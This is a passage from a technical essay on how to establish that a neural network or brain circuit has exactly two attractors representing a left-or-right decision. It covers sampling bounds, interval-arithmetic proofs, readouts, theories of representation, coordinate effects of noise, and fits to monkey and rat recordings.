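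However, the equation for ψ has unwanted solutions. One is zero throughout a basin, so it doesn't mark the boundary. If a system makes two independent choices, another solution may be zero on the boundary for the first choice but not the second, so it would miss half of the borders between the four basins. Dabholkar and Barak reduce these problems by adding a penalty and combining several functions, but they offer no theoretical guarantee that the result is accurate.

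### What random starts can rule out

Random sampling requires no special structure in the network. We draw starting states from some region, run the network from each until it settles, and check whether it has reached a new attractor. If an attractor's basin fills a fraction p of the region, a single random start misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent starts all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01, this probability falls below 0.05 when n reaches 299.

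If 299 random starts reveal no new attractor, we can exclude, at 95% confidence, any further attractor whose basin fills more than 1% of the sampled region. This means that if such an attractor existed, we would have had at least a 95% chance of finding it. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the network has no further attractors.

For small p, the required number of starts is about 3/p, so ruling out a basin of 0.1% takes about 3,000 starts. Ceni and colleagues used 100 runs to find two responses in their context network, which rules out another response only if its basin fills more than about 3% of the sampled states. The calculation also assumes that each run is long enough. At u = 0.38500, a run of 100 time units can end near the ghost and look like a third result.

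As we saw, a basin's share of the starting states depends on how we draw them, so the choice can determine whether a search finds every attractor. For example, suppose the states from x = −3 to x = −2 form the basin of an extra attractor. If we draw x evenly between −3 and 3, the basin fills 17% of the range, and 299 starts will almost certainly find it. If another observer draws X = eˣ evenly over the same states, the basin fills only 0.4% of the range, and 299 starts will miss it more than a quarter of the time.

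In high dimensions, basins normally fill a small percentage of the sampled box. A basin that covers half the range of each of 15 units fills 2⁻¹⁵ of the box, or about 0.003%, and we would need almost 100,000 starts to rule out such a basin. With 1,000 units, a basin that covers 90% of every unit's range fills less than one part in 10⁴⁵ of the box.

We can instead draw the starting states from real trials, with some added noise. This shows how often the network would reach another attractor in normal use, which may be what matters for its behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about the rest of the state space.

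The same formula does not apply directly to minimising q, because the optimiser follows a different path from the network. It therefore reaches a sink from a different set of states than the network does, so a sink with a large basin can still be hard for the optimiser to find.

### When does a search become a proof?

Proving that a network has at least two attractors is much easier than proving that it has exactly two. For a network that moves in steps, we only need to find two separate boxes, each of which the network's rule maps into itself while shrinking all distances inside it by at least a fixed factor. Each box then contains exactly one sink. We can prove this despite rounding errors by using interval arithmetic, in which the computer replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain the true value.

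Intervals can also exclude fixed points. In the system dx/dt = x − x³, consider the range from 0.3 to 0.5. Since x is at least 0.3 and x³ is at most 0.125, the velocity is at least 0.175 and the range contains no fixed point. For the range from 0.1 to 0.5, the same calculation gives a lower limit of −0.025, which doesn't rule out a fixed point, so we have to split the range and try again. Between −0.1 and 0.1, the slope 1 − 3x² is always positive and the velocity changes sign, so there is exactly one fixed point. We can prove that a list of fixed points is complete by covering the whole region with ranges shown to contain either no fixed point or exactly one.

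Interval arithmetic can require too much computation. If we divide the range of each unit into ten parts, 15 units give 10¹⁵ boxes. None of the studies above used the method on a trained network. A reduced model is far easier to cover. For example, Marraffa and colleagues' polynomial of degree five has at most five fixed points. But a proof about the polynomial would apply to the 100-unit network only if we could put a strict limit on the error of the reduction.

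Ruling out cycles and chaotic attractors takes a separate argument. The best one uses an energy function, a quantity that falls along every path except at fixed points. The network then can't return to a state it has left, so it has no cycles. In the small example, the height of the landscape is an energy function. When u is zero, solving x − x³ = 0 gives all the fixed points, so the example provably has exactly two attractors. The network rule in the first section also has an energy function if the recurrent weights are symmetric and σ is strictly increasing, but training does not normally produce symmetric weights.

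Eisenmann and colleagues' two-choice network falls between these cases. It has only 64 linear regions, so we could solve the fixed-point equation in each one, using exact fractions to avoid rounding. If every equation has a single solution, this would prove the list of fixed points complete. Finding all two-step cycles would mean checking up to 4,096 combinations of regions, and finding all five-step cycles up to about a billion, with no obvious cycle length at which to stop. The network's two sinks are well established, but the conclusion that it has no other attractors is based on a search rather than a proof.

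## What makes the two basins stand for left and right?

Even if we prove that a network has exactly two sinks under a given input, with a saddle on the boundary between their basins, we won't know which sink stands for left, or whether either has anything to do with turning.

In the small example with u = 0, replacing x by −x leaves dx/dt = x − x³ unchanged and swaps the two sinks, so we could just as well have called the sink at x = 1 "left" instead of "right". Evidence breaks this symmetry. At u = 0.2, observers can agree on which sink recovers faster from a disturbance, but recovering faster does not make that sink stand for "right".

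The same two sinks could also stand for "go" and "wait", or hold a rule, like the two responses in the context network of Ceni and colleagues. Counting attractors gives only their number, so what each one stands for has to be determined some other way.

### Adding a readout

The readout can determine which basin stands for left and which for right. R(s) is the action that follows when the network is in state s. In a robot, R describes physical parts such as the output weights and the motors, so an observer can't choose it freely the way they can choose a decoder.

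An observer who describes the state as z = f(s), where f is a smooth recoding, has to rewrite the readout as well:

R′(z) = R(f⁻¹(z))

The new readout R′ translates z back into the old coordinates and then applies the old readout R. So R′(f(s)) = R(s), and both observers attach the same action to the same state. Since f maps sinks to sinks and basins to basins, each basin's action is also invariant.

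In the small example, let the readout be "right if x > 0, otherwise left". In the earlier coordinates X = e^x and Y = y + x², it becomes "right if X > 1, otherwise left", and the two sinks still give right and left. If the second observer mistakenly kept "right if the first coordinate is above 0", every state would seem to give "right", because X is always positive.

Adding the readout also removes the symmetry between the sinks. Replacing x by −x still leaves the equation of motion unchanged, but it changes the readout to "right if x < 0".

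This works only if we can identify the actions. An analyst who records motor voltages without knowing how the motors are wired still can't tell which voltages move the robot left. "Left" ultimately means the direction in which the robot moves. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make a similar simplification by taking the meaning of a system's inputs and outputs as given and asking how the states in between acquire theirs.

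Some readouts don't connect the basins to different actions. Suppose the robot goes right if y > 0 and ignores x. Both sinks then give the same output, because y is zero at each. While y is decaying, the action depends on y's starting value. Copies that start at (0.01, 1) and (−0.01, 1) move toward different sinks, but both give "right". A copy that starts at (3, −2) gives "left" as it moves toward the right-hand sink.

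Or suppose the robot goes right if x > 2. Both sinks then give "left". A copy that starts at x = 3 gives "right" for less than a tenth of a time unit and "left" from then on. The network has the same two attractors with all three readouts, but only the first readout uses them to choose between left and right.

### When the threshold is not on the boundary

A readout's threshold doesn't have to coincide with the basin boundary. If the robot goes right when x > 0.5, the sinks at 1 and −1 still lie on opposite sides of the threshold, so the robot takes the correct action for the basin once the network settles. But a state between 0 and 0.5 is in the right-hand basin and makes the robot go left until x rises above 0.5.

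For u = 0, x/√(1 − x²) grows in proportion to e^t, so we can calculate how long the disagreement lasts. A state that starts at x = 0.3 crosses the threshold after 0.6 time units, while one that starts at 0.01 takes 4.1. If the robot acts at time T, the starting states that give the wrong action for their basin lie between zero and roughly 0.58e^(−T). This upper limit is about 0.21 for T = 1 and 0.03 for T = 3. If the robot can wait, the dynamics therefore gradually correct the errors caused by a badly placed threshold, as long as the threshold lies between the two sinks.

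The readout's threshold can rarely match the boundary between the basins exactly. Evidence moves the boundary, while the readout usually stays fixed. In a large network the boundary may also be curved, whereas a readout that sums weighted activities has a flat threshold.

Some mismatches persist. With u = 0.2, the right-hand sink lies at x = 1.09, so a readout with its threshold at x = 1.05 gives "right". When the evidence ends, the sink moves back to x = 1 and the output changes to "left", even though the network's state is still in the right-hand basin.

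A readout can avoid most of the early errors with a third output, "no action yet". The robot could go right when the state is above 0.5, go left when it is below −0.5 and wait in between. The firing-rate threshold in Wong and Wang's model works similarly. Noise or new evidence can still carry the state across the boundary after the robot has acted.

### Pushing the state across the boundary

To test whether the basins determine the action, we can hold the input constant, briefly push the network's state, let it settle and see which action the network produces. The action must change if the push moves the state across the boundary between the basins, and must stay the same if a push of equal size leaves the state in its original basin.

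In the small example, the state starts at the right-hand sink, (1, 0), and the readout is "right if x > 0". Pushing x down by 1.5 takes the state to −0.5, and it then moves to the left-hand sink, which changes the action to "left". Pushing x up by 1.5, or pushing y by 1.5, leaves the state in the right-hand basin, and it returns to the sink. If the readout uses only y, the push across the boundary does not change the action. None of these pushes has a lasting effect on the action if the threshold is at x = 2.

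The equal-sized push controls for the possibility that any strong disturbance changes the action. However, observers can disagree about which pushes are equal in size. In the coordinates X and Y, the three pushes above have lengths of 2.2, 10.8 and 1.5.

A series of graded pushes avoids this problem. If the state starts at x = 1, pushing it down by 0.9 leaves it at 0.1 and the network goes right, while pushing it down by 1.1 leaves it at −0.1 and the network goes left. Whatever lengths observers assign to the pushes, they all find that the outcome changes at the boundary.

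A network can pass the test even if its basins don't stand for left and right. Suppose a cue c is +1 when it points right and −1 when it points left, and the readout is "right if xc > 0". When x = 1 the robot follows the cue, and when x = −1 it does the opposite. If we ran the test only with c = 1, the basins would appear to stand for "right" and "left". With c = −1 they would appear reversed. The basins stand for two rules about how to use the cue, and we can discover this only by repeating the test with different cues.

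The test can also fail even though the network does use its basins. Suppose two independent copies of the network control the same wheels, and the robot goes right if x > 0 in either copy. When both copies are at their right-hand sinks, pushing one across its boundary doesn't change the action, but pushing both at once does. In this case we should push the state of the pair and count the pair's attractors. The pair has four sinks, three of which lead to "right".

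### Why correlation is weaker evidence

A match between the network's basin and the action on each trial doesn't show that the basin causes the action, because something else could cause both. Checking for a match is, however, much easier than pushing the network and seeing whether the action changes. Suppose the same evidence goes to our two-sink network and to a separate circuit that steers the wheels. Each picks the side the evidence favours on 95% of trials, and their errors are independent. The basin and the action then agree on 90.5% of trials (0.95² + 0.05²), even though pushing the two-sink network would never change the action.

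*Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) describes this causal structure and another in which the action comes first. For example, neurons that monitor an animal's performance could match its behaviour without producing it. Similarly, a copy of the motor command could push a two-sink network into the matching basin after another circuit had made the choice.

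Errors help separate these possibilities. If we look only at trials where the evidence favours right, the steering circuit in the example goes right 95% of the time whichever basin the other network is in, and the correlation disappears. A correlation that survives when we hold the evidence fixed must have some other source. Pohl and colleagues also recommend checking whether the evidence still helps predict the action once we know the internal state. If it doesn't, the state probably carries all the evidence that reaches the action. Even when both checks succeed, the action may have caused the state, or a third circuit may have caused both, and sometimes only an intervention can rule out these possibilities.

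*Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) discusses a brain-imaging experiment in which people had to distinguish shapes. Classifiers could read the shape's category from activity in two visual regions. With one region, the classifiers succeeded on trials where the person answered correctly and failed on the others. The other region showed no such difference. This suggests that only the first region's information guided the answers. Ritchie and colleagues still think a link with behaviour is not enough to show that the brain uses a region's information, because that information can reliably correlate with what the brain uses without being used itself.

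### What a representation requires

Passing the causal test shows that the basins control the action. Whether they also represent left and right depends on what we require of a representation, and there is no agreed standard. Pohl and colleagues note that neuroscientists report high uncertainty about what counts as evidence. But three requirements recur: the state must correlate with something, a later stage must use it, and it must have a function that makes errors possible.

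Ritchie and colleagues cover the first two by defining a representation as an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. By this standard, decoding alone is a poor guide even where neuroscientists already know a lot about what an area does. In one of their examples, classifiers reached 86% accuracy in the primary visual cortex but only 65% in an area that specialises in visual motion.

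The third requirement is prominent in *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2022). Penn Today's *Defining neural representation* explains the three aspects with a mouse that sees a predator. Some neural activity correlates with the predator, causes the mouse to run away, and exists so that the mouse will survive. An earlier version of the paper, *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience* (2021), also required exclusivity, which means that if either of two parallel populations is enough to produce the behaviour, neither can be *the* representation. The two networks that control the same wheels are such a case.

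The purpose matters because without it nothing counts as a mistake. Suppose the evidence favours right, but noise carries the state into the left-hand basin and the robot goes left. If the basin is supposed to match the evidence, the network has misrepresented the evidence, but if the basin only stands for the coming action, the network is correct. The two sinks and the readout are the same under both interpretations.

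Training can determine what the two basins stand for. Two networks could have identical dynamics and readouts, but one got its weights in training because they steered the robot towards the side with more evidence, and the other because they steered it away from that side. When the evidence favours right and the robot goes right, the first network has succeeded and the second has failed. Counting attractors can't distinguish the two networks, and neither can the causal test, because the difference is in how they were trained.

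The 2021 paper calls this kind of account backward-looking because it derives a component's function from what the component was selected for. Forward-looking accounts derive the function from the goals that the system pursues now and would still reach from different starting points and despite obstacles. They don't require a history of selection, but they have to explain which systems have goals, since a marble in a bowl is robust in the same sense as a network that settles at the same sink after many different pushes.

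Geiger and colleagues also point out that if a network fails on certain inputs, we can always describe it as perfectly executing a slightly different algorithm that includes those failures. To call them errors, we need a reason to prefer the algorithm that the network follows only approximately. That algorithm may be simpler, for instance, or the larger system may correct the failures.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish three levels of representation rather than trying to settle on one definition. A state is a representation on the first level if it carries information, on the second if that information is useful or easy to use, and on the third if the system uses it. When the readout ignores x, the basins in the small example can still represent the evidence on the first level, but not on the third.

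Recording which basin the network enters distinguishes a misrepresentation from the misuse of a correct state. Someone wearing prism glasses may reach to the wrong side of an object although the visual system still has the information needed to locate it. Similarly, if we swap the wires between our robot's network and its wheels, the network enters the correct basin but the robot turns the wrong way. When the evidence favours right, the network is in the right-hand basin if the error is misuse and in the left-hand basin if it is misrepresentation.

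Sceptics doubt that talk of representation adds anything here. *Predictive processing and the representation wars* argues that a theory of function can determine what a representation is about only after we have decided that it is a representation. Few people would say that a light switch represents light and darkness, for example, even though it has two stable positions with an unstable one between them, a lamp as its "readout", and a purpose. The switch also passes the causal test, since a push past the midpoint changes the lamp and a smaller push does not.

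The memory attractors of a decision circuit are stronger candidates for representation than choice attractors that disappear with the stimulus. During a delay the evidence is gone, and the earlier stimulus can affect the later action only through the network's state. Baker, Lange and colleagues call abilities that depend on absent or abstract things "representation-hungry", because they are hard to explain by the current interaction with the environment alone. But the switch also stays where someone left it, so memory alone isn't enough to overcome the sceptic's objection. The case is stronger if the remembered state guides different actions when the circumstances change.

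### One device, several functions

Even if we know everything about how a device works physically, we may not be able to say which function it computes. Oron Shagrir has developed this argument since 2001. *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, by Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, illustrates it with a device that has three stable output ranges: low (0–3 volts), middle (4–6) and high (7–10). Its two inputs have the same three ranges. The output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both inputs are low, and middle otherwise.

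Suppose we want to read the device as a logic gate, so that every voltage counts as true (T) or false (F). We could count only "high" as true, or both "middle" and "high".

| Inputs | Output | Only high is true | Middle and high are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | middle | T, T → F | T, T → T |
| high, middle | high | T, F → T | T, T → T |
| high, low | high | T, F → T | T, F → T |
| middle, middle | middle | F, F → F | T, T → T |
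| middle, low | middle | F, F → F | T, F → T |
| low, low | low | F, F → F | F, F → F |

The device computes "exactly one input is true" (XOR) with the first grouping and "at least one input is true" (OR) with the second. The function also depends on the labels. If we keep the second grouping but swap true and false, OR becomes AND.

Shagrir thinks the device implements all these structures at once but typically computes only one of them, and the content of its states determines which. David Chalmers, by contrast, accepts that a system can perform several computations and does not find this alarming. Some philosophers think the real computation is the one that distinguishes all three ranges, and others think it depends on how the device interacts with its surroundings.

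Exactly two attractors remove most of the freedom in grouping. We can divide three states into two groups in three ways, but two states in only one. (For this device, the third way, "middle" against the rest, does not give a function at all. Two high inputs produce "middle" and a high and a low input produce "high", although both pairs of inputs come from the same group.)

This is another reason to search for further attractors. If a decision network also has a waiting state, we can group its three attractors as "left" and "not left", "right" and "not right", or "decided" and "undecided". A readout with only two outputs would use one of these groupings, but a later circuit might use another.

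Sutter and colleagues found that any network can implement any algorithm if arbitrary mappings are allowed. Limiting the groups to whole basins also partly addresses this problem. Geiger and colleagues accept a permissive notion of implementation but think that a good explanation must also predict behaviour in new cases. Basins meet this requirement to some extent, because they can be used to predict the eventual action from every starting state under the given input, including states the network has never visited.

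The attractors move with the evidence, however, so a circuit that measured x precisely could use the same network to gauge the evidence. The two attractors divide the states into two lasting outcomes, but they don't rule out a graded signal within each outcome.

A fixed readout removes only part of the ambiguity of labels. Nobody can swap "left" and "right", because they are movements in the world, but "true" and "false" are still interchangeable. Suppose a network enters its right-hand basin only if two cues both point right. It computes AND if "right" counts as true, and OR if "left" counts as true. Both descriptions predict the same turn on every trial, so this ambiguity does not matter if the question is only whether the network chooses between left and right.

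A more serious question is what the basin represents. In the moving-dots experiment, leftward dots, a target on the left and an eye movement to the left all occur together, so a basin that leads to "left" could represent any of them. Pohl and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with apples. If all the ripe ones are red, activity that tracks colour looks like activity that tracks ripeness until someone presents a ripe green apple. The equivalent here is to change the task, for instance by requiring a movement to the right when the dots drift left. The basin represents the direction of the dots if it still goes with them, and the upcoming movement if it goes with that instead.

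## Can two attractors be established from noisy recordings?

We can read the equations of a trained network directly, but for a brain we have only recordings of some of its neurons, and noise keeps their activity from ever settling completely. If a histogram of the activity has two peaks, the activity spends most of its time near two values. This suggests that the circuit has two attractors, but it isn't conclusive.

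### Why the number of peaks depends on the observer

Take the simplest system with one attractor and add noise:

dX/dt = −X + √(2D) ξ(t)

Here ξ(t) is white noise, meaning independent random kicks, and D sets their strength. Without noise, every state goes to zero. Noise keeps X fluctuating around zero, and its long-run distribution is Gaussian with variance D, so a histogram of X has one peak.

Suppose a second observer records Y = tanh(X), which smoothly maps the line onto the interval from −1 to 1. This could easily happen in practice, since many model units turn their total input into an output this way, so one observer may record inputs and the other outputs. The range from X = 0 to 0.1 keeps almost the same width in Y, but the range from X = 2 to 2.1 becomes 0.9640 to 0.9705, which is about 16 times narrower. The state spends the same share of its time in that range for both observers,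 so the second observer's density there is about 16 times higher. In general, the new density is the old one divided by the local stretching factor |dY/dX|. For tanh, this means multiplying it by cosh²(X).

The Gaussian falls away from zero while cosh² rises. The two effects balance where

X = 2D tanh(X)

Near zero, tanh(X) is almost equal to X, so this equation has solutions other than X = 0 only if 2D is greater than 1. The histogram of Y therefore has a single peak when D is at most 1/2 and two peaks with a dip between them when D is greater than 1/2, although the system still has one attractor. For D = 1, the peaks are at Y = ±0.96, and the density there is 1.9 times the density at zero.

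Changing coordinates can also remove peaks. Diks and Wagener (2005), in *Equivalence and Bifurcations of Finite Order Stochastic Processes*, point out that every process on a line with a smooth long-run density has a coordinate in which that density is flat. We get this coordinate by replacing each value with the share of time that the activity spends below it. The small example then has no peaks, although it still has two sinks. They also note that recording the same data on a linear or a logarithmic scale may lead to different conclusions. We could keep the number of peaks fixed by allowing only recodings that preserve volumes, but this would exclude both the logarithm and tanh.

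It doesn't help to count sinks in the average velocity instead. Suppose an observer of the one-attractor system records Y = X/2 + sinh(2X)/4, which stretches the outer states more than the inner ones. Kicks that are equally large in both directions in X are then larger outwards than inwards in Y. The average velocity of Y works out as

cosh²(X) · (−X + 2D tanh(X))

which is zero at the same places as before. For D = 1, this observer finds that the activity moves away from zero on average until Y reaches about ±6.7, and counts two sinks. The invariance proof was about the network's rule without noise, and an average over noisy steps isn't the same thing.

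### What observers of noisy activity agree on

An observer who records X and one who records tanh(X) measure the same switching times if they share a clock and translate the thresholds. X crosses zero exactly when tanh(X) does, and it crosses 1 exactly when tanh(X) crosses tanh(1), about 0.76.

These times separate the two cases well. In the one-attractor system with D = 1, a state that starts at one of the false peaks takes 1.4 time units on average to return to zero, not much longer than the 1 time unit a disturbance takes to shrink to 37%. In the small example, dx/dt = x − x³ with noise of strength D = 0.05, a disturbance near a sink shrinks to 37% in half a time unit, but the state takes about 350 time units on average to reach the boundary. Halving D raises this average to about 50,000. Such a large gap between recovery time and switching time is good evidence of a barrier, and no fixed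 recoding can remove the gap.

Diks and Wagener credit Hartelman and colleagues with a classification that also gives an invariant way to count peaks, based on how often a process crosses each level. If we sample a noisy process at short, regular intervals, the number of crossings at a level is proportional to the density multiplied by the noise strength at that level. Tanh divides the density by the stretching factor and multiplies the noise strength by it, so the product stays the same. Both observers therefore find one peak in the one-attractor system's crossing counts.

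In a coordinate where the noise is equally strong everywhere, the product has the same shape as the density. If there is only one variable, every peak of the density then lies at a sink and every dip at an unstable point. But the peaks can be faint. In the small example, the density at the sinks is about 150 times the density at the saddle when D = 0.05, but only 1.3 times when D = 1.

Diks and Wagener thought that level crossings would be too restrictive for processes that move in steps, and proposed a different invariant, the dependency ratio. It is the joint probability density of two successive values divided by the density they would have if they were independent. Every stretching factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. If we sample the small example every 5 time units with D = 0.05, and record only which side of zero the state is on, the ratio is close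 to 2 for two samples on the same side and close to 0 for two on opposite sides. For the one-attractor system it is close to 1 in both cases, because the state is almost independent of where it was 5 time units earlier.

All these measures need recordings long enough to contain many switches. In most decision experiments the animal chooses within a second or two and the trial ends, so researchers fit a model of the dynamics to many short trials instead.

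### A landscape fitted to monkeys' decisions

In *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025) recorded neurons in the dorsal premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, while two monkeys judged whether a checkerboard of 225 squares had more red or green ones. The monkeys touched the target of that colour, on the left or right, as soon as they were ready. Some neurons gradually raised or lowered their firing before the choice, but most had more complicated patterns.

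The model explains all of these patterns with a single hidden variable x, which moves according to

dx/dt = −D Φ′(x) + √(2D) ξ(t)

Φ is a potential, a landscape like the one in the small example. Each trial starts at a random x drawn from a fitted distribution and ends when x first reaches −1 or 1, which stand for the two choices. Each neuron has its own tuning curve, a function that gives its firing rate at every value of x, so two neurons with different activity can follow the same variable. The researchers inferred the potential and the tuning curves from the spikes, without choosing a shape for either in advance.

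The tuning curves are so flexible that, without a further constraint, the potential could have any shape. We could recode x as z = g(x) and rewrite every tuning curve to match, and the predicted spikes would stay the same. The model prevents this by requiring the noise strength D to be the same at every x, since a nonlinear recoding would make the noise stronger in some places than in others. Only shifting, stretching and flipping x remain, and setting the ends at −1 and 1 leaves only the flip. For a single variable, requiring constant D loses no generality as long as the noise varies smoothly and never vanishes, because some recoding then always makes it constant.

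Genkin and colleagues fitted each neuron separately, then groups of simultaneously recorded neurons with one shared x. The evidence favoured left or right and was easier or harder, which gave four conditions, and they let only the potential differ between them. A typical potential slopes almost evenly down from the starting point to the correct choice and has a barrier on the other side. An error occurs when noise carries x over that barrier. Easier stimuli gave steeper slopes and higher barriers.

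| | Monkey T, neurons | Monkey O, neurons | Monkey T, groups | Monkey O, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits attempted | 128 | 88 | 15 | 15 |
| Fits that converged | 117 | 67 | 11 | 13 |
| One barrier in all four conditions | 102 | 66 | 9 | 13 |
| No barrier in at least one condition | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second barrier in at least one condition | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

These numbers cover only the neurons that had enough spikes and trials and above-median selectivity for the choice. If fits that did not converge are included in the total, 80% of monkey T's neurons and 75% of monkey O's had one barrier throughout.

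The main alternative was drift–diffusion, in which evidence pushes x steadily towards one of two thresholds. The potential is then a straight slope with no barrier. Replacing the fitted potentials with straight lines made the observed spikes significantly less likely, but it did not worsen predictions of the monkeys' choices. The flexible group model predicted them with a median accuracy of 90% in one monkey and 73% in the other, and a version with straight-line potentials and tuning curves was equally accurate. As with the maze bot, models with different dynamics can predict the choice well.

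The shared variable is better supported. In monkey T, the activity of the other neurons in a group predicted a neuron's spikes better than did that neuron's own average response on trials with the same choice and difficulty. In monkey O, the difference was not significant (P = 0.07).

### A barrier between two thresholds

In the typical fit by Genkin and colleagues, a barrier separates two slopes, each leading down to a threshold. They take the barrier as a sign of an attractor mechanism, but the fit does not contain two wells. The model stops at the thresholds, and any sinks would have to lie at or beyond them.

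A system with no sinks can have such a landscape. In dx/dt = x + 0.2, the potential is highest at x = −0.2 and falls away on both sides. If x starts at zero and the trial ends when x reaches −1 or 1, the potential slopes down towards the right-hand choice and has a barrier on the way to the left-hand one, as in the monkeys. Without these thresholds, x would grow in magnitude without limit.

Firing rates can't grow without limit, so the activity must end up somewhere after it crosses a threshold. But both sides of the threshold could lead to the same attractor, as the two lobes of the maze bot's activity probably did. By the time the activity gets there, the monkey has also started to move its hand, which changes the input to the premotor cortex.

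The number of barriers can also differ from the number of unstable points. Genkin and colleagues counted a dip in the potential next to a threshold as a barrier too, because x has to climb out of it to reach the threshold. A potential with one barrier could therefore have a single sink inside the fitted range and no unstable point.

A comparison with a known network supports the existence of two attractors. The researchers simulated Wang's spiking model of decisions, which has two choice attractors with a saddle between them, and fitted the same one-variable model to four of its neurons. The fitted potentials had one barrier and looked like those from the monkeys, so a network with two attractors is enough to produce the observed landscape. Testing whether two attractors are necessary would require fitting the model to networks without them.

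### Two phases in the rat's decision

In *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the classic two-attractor model more directly against rival models. Twelve rats kept their heads still while they listened to random clicks from the left and right, then turned to the side with more clicks to get a drop of water. The researchers recorded from six regions of the frontal cortex and striatum, averaging about 318 neurons per probe per session.

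Clicks are useful here because they are brief. Just after a click, the change in activity includes its effect, while between clicks it comes mostly from the circuit itself. The fitted model has the form

dz/dt = F(z, u) + noise

where z is a hidden state, u is the clicks, and an artificial neural network represents F. The researchers could then separate F(z, 0), the motion without clicks, from the extra motion that a click produces. Two hidden variables were enough to describe the recordings well.

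They compared this free model with a constrained one that could represent three older hypotheses:

- **Two attractors:** the state moves slowly along a line between two sinks, as in Wang's model.
- **Line attractor with ends:** the circuit can hold any amount of evidence along a line, with a sink at each end for a completed choice.
- **Tilted line attractor:** clicks push the state off the line in another direction, and the circuit's own dynamics carry it back to a new place on the line.

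In 27 sessions, the free model predicted the neurons' average responses significantly better than the constrained one, although it had far more parameters to estimate. In the fitted dynamics, the state at first moves mainly in response to clicks, and the circuit's own motion is slow in both directions. Later the circuit's own motion dominates and moves the state in a new direction, nearly at right angles to the first, and further clicks have little effect.

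Luo and colleagues proposed that the rat commits to its choice at this turn. To estimate when the turn happens on each trial, they built a simpler model in which one variable adds up the clicks until it reaches a bound, and each neuron then changes how it responds to that variable. They could identify a commitment time in 34.7% of trials. They tested the proposal on 9,397 trials in which the estimated time was neither too early nor too late in the stimulus. Clicks influenced the rat's choice until the estimated time, when their influence dropped abruptly to zero.

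This is strong evidence for a commitment, but it doesn't settle how many attractors there are, because small inputs have little effect on either a state deep inside a basin or a circuit that has closed off its input. The fitted flow is also incomplete. In the example session, it is shown only where at least 50 of 5,000 simulated one-second trajectories went. The state is still moving at the left and right edges of this area, and any sinks would lie further out.

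The rat data are evidence against the usual arrangement of two attractors, but not against two attractors in general. The researchers point out that a circuit could have separate attractors that do not lie at the ends of a slow line. Some of the contrast between the two phases also rests on angles and speeds, which depend on the choice of coordinates.

The monkey result, with one variable, and the rat result, with two, may be more alike than they appear. In the monkey model, each neuron's firing rate can rise and fall as x grows, so one variable can trace a curved path through the space of firing rates. In the rat model, each neuron's rate can only rise or only fall along any straight line through the hidden space. Genkin and colleagues argue that models with such a restriction need extra variables to describe a curved path. The rats' turn might partly be such a curve, and in the simpler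 rat model a single variable reproduces it once the neurons' responses can change at the bound.

### How a fit can invent attractors

A model that is too flexible can create wells out of noise. In three of the monkey fits, one for a single neuron and two for groups, Genkin and colleagues found potentials about 20 units deep instead of the usual 2. x needed very strong noise to escape such deep wells, and the model then predicted reaction times of about 10 milliseconds instead of 500. Testing on new trials would not have revealed the error, because the model predicted the new spikes about as well as the old ones. To guard against such errors, the researchers fitted two halves of the trials separately and kept only the features of the landscape that appeared in both, but these three fits passed this check. The researchers recognised them by their implausible values, including firing rates of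 hundreds of spikes per second, and left them out.

Unrecorded neurons are harder to guard against, because their effects are really present in the data and need not produce implausible values. As noted earlier, Qian and colleagues showed that a network trained to imitate part of another network can end up with a different mechanism. A one-variable example shows how a second attractor can arise in this way. Let the recorded activity obey

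dx/dt = −x + h + √(2D) ξ(t)

where h is input from unrecorded neurons, which is 1 on half of the trials and −1 on the others. On any one trial, the recorded neurons have a single sink, at x = h. If we pool the trials once the activity has settled and calculate the average velocity at each x, we get

−x + tanh(x/D)

For D = 0.25, this rule has sinks very close to 1 and −1 and an unstable point at zero. A unit that excites itself strongly enough to hold two states follows exactly the same rule. We have mistaken a difference in the input for a property of the recorded circuit. A bad choice of coordinate did not cause this mistake, because the noise is constant.

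The invented model wrongly predicts that noise will carry the state from one sink to the other after about 20 time units on average, whereas the real activity never switches sides for good within a trial. We would notice this error if trials lasted hundreds of time units, but probably not if they lasted five.

### How a fit can miss them

A model can only learn about states that the activity visits. Suppose every recorded trial of the small example stays between x = 0.8 and 1.2. The quadratic rule

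dx/dt = −2(x − 1) − 3(x − 1)²

matches the true velocity to within 0.008 over this whole range. It has a sink at 1 and an unstable point at 1/3, but below 1/3 the state runs off to minus infinity. The left-hand sink is missing, and more data from the same range would hardly help.

Decision experiments face this problem whenever animals perform well. Genkin and colleagues analysed only the four hardest difficulty levels for each monkey, because the monkeys made too few errors on easier trials to show the shape of the landscape on the incorrect side. When they found a second barrier, it was usually shallow and close to the incorrect choice, where they had the least data.

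Even if a model recovers the right hidden states, it may have the wrong rule for how they change. Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, showed this with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the classic model of how a neuron produces a spike. Three hidden variables in the equations, called gates, control the flow of sodium and potassium through the cell's membrane. The researchers simulated 2,600 recordings, trained models on the current and voltage alone, and then compared the models' hidden states with the true gates.

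In experiments that hold the voltage at chosen values, a simple decoder could recover the fastest gate with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then translated the learned velocities into the coordinates of the gates, using the same chain rule as in the invariance proof, and found that these velocities disagreed badly with the true equations for the fastest gate. The test gave good agreement when the researchers applied it to known invertible recodings of the true equations, so it was not too strict.

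This happens partly because small errors in fast variables cause large errors in velocity. If a decoded gate is wrong by e and its time constant is τ, this alone adds an error of −e/τ to its velocity. For an error of 0.01, the velocity error has a magnitude of 0.002 per millisecond when τ is 5 milliseconds, but 0.1 per millisecond when τ is 0.1 milliseconds. The learned rule can add a further error, which may cancel the first or make it worse. Errors in velocity affect a count of attractors more than errors in the decoded state do. In the small example, a constant velocity error of 0.4 would remove a sink, just as an input of u = 0.4 does.

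High scores may also fail to carry over to new conditions. With three hidden variables, Zang and colleagues recovered the gates with an average R² of 0.995 for the kinds of stimulation used in training, but only 0.378 for new kinds. With six hidden variables, the average for new kinds rose to 0.841.

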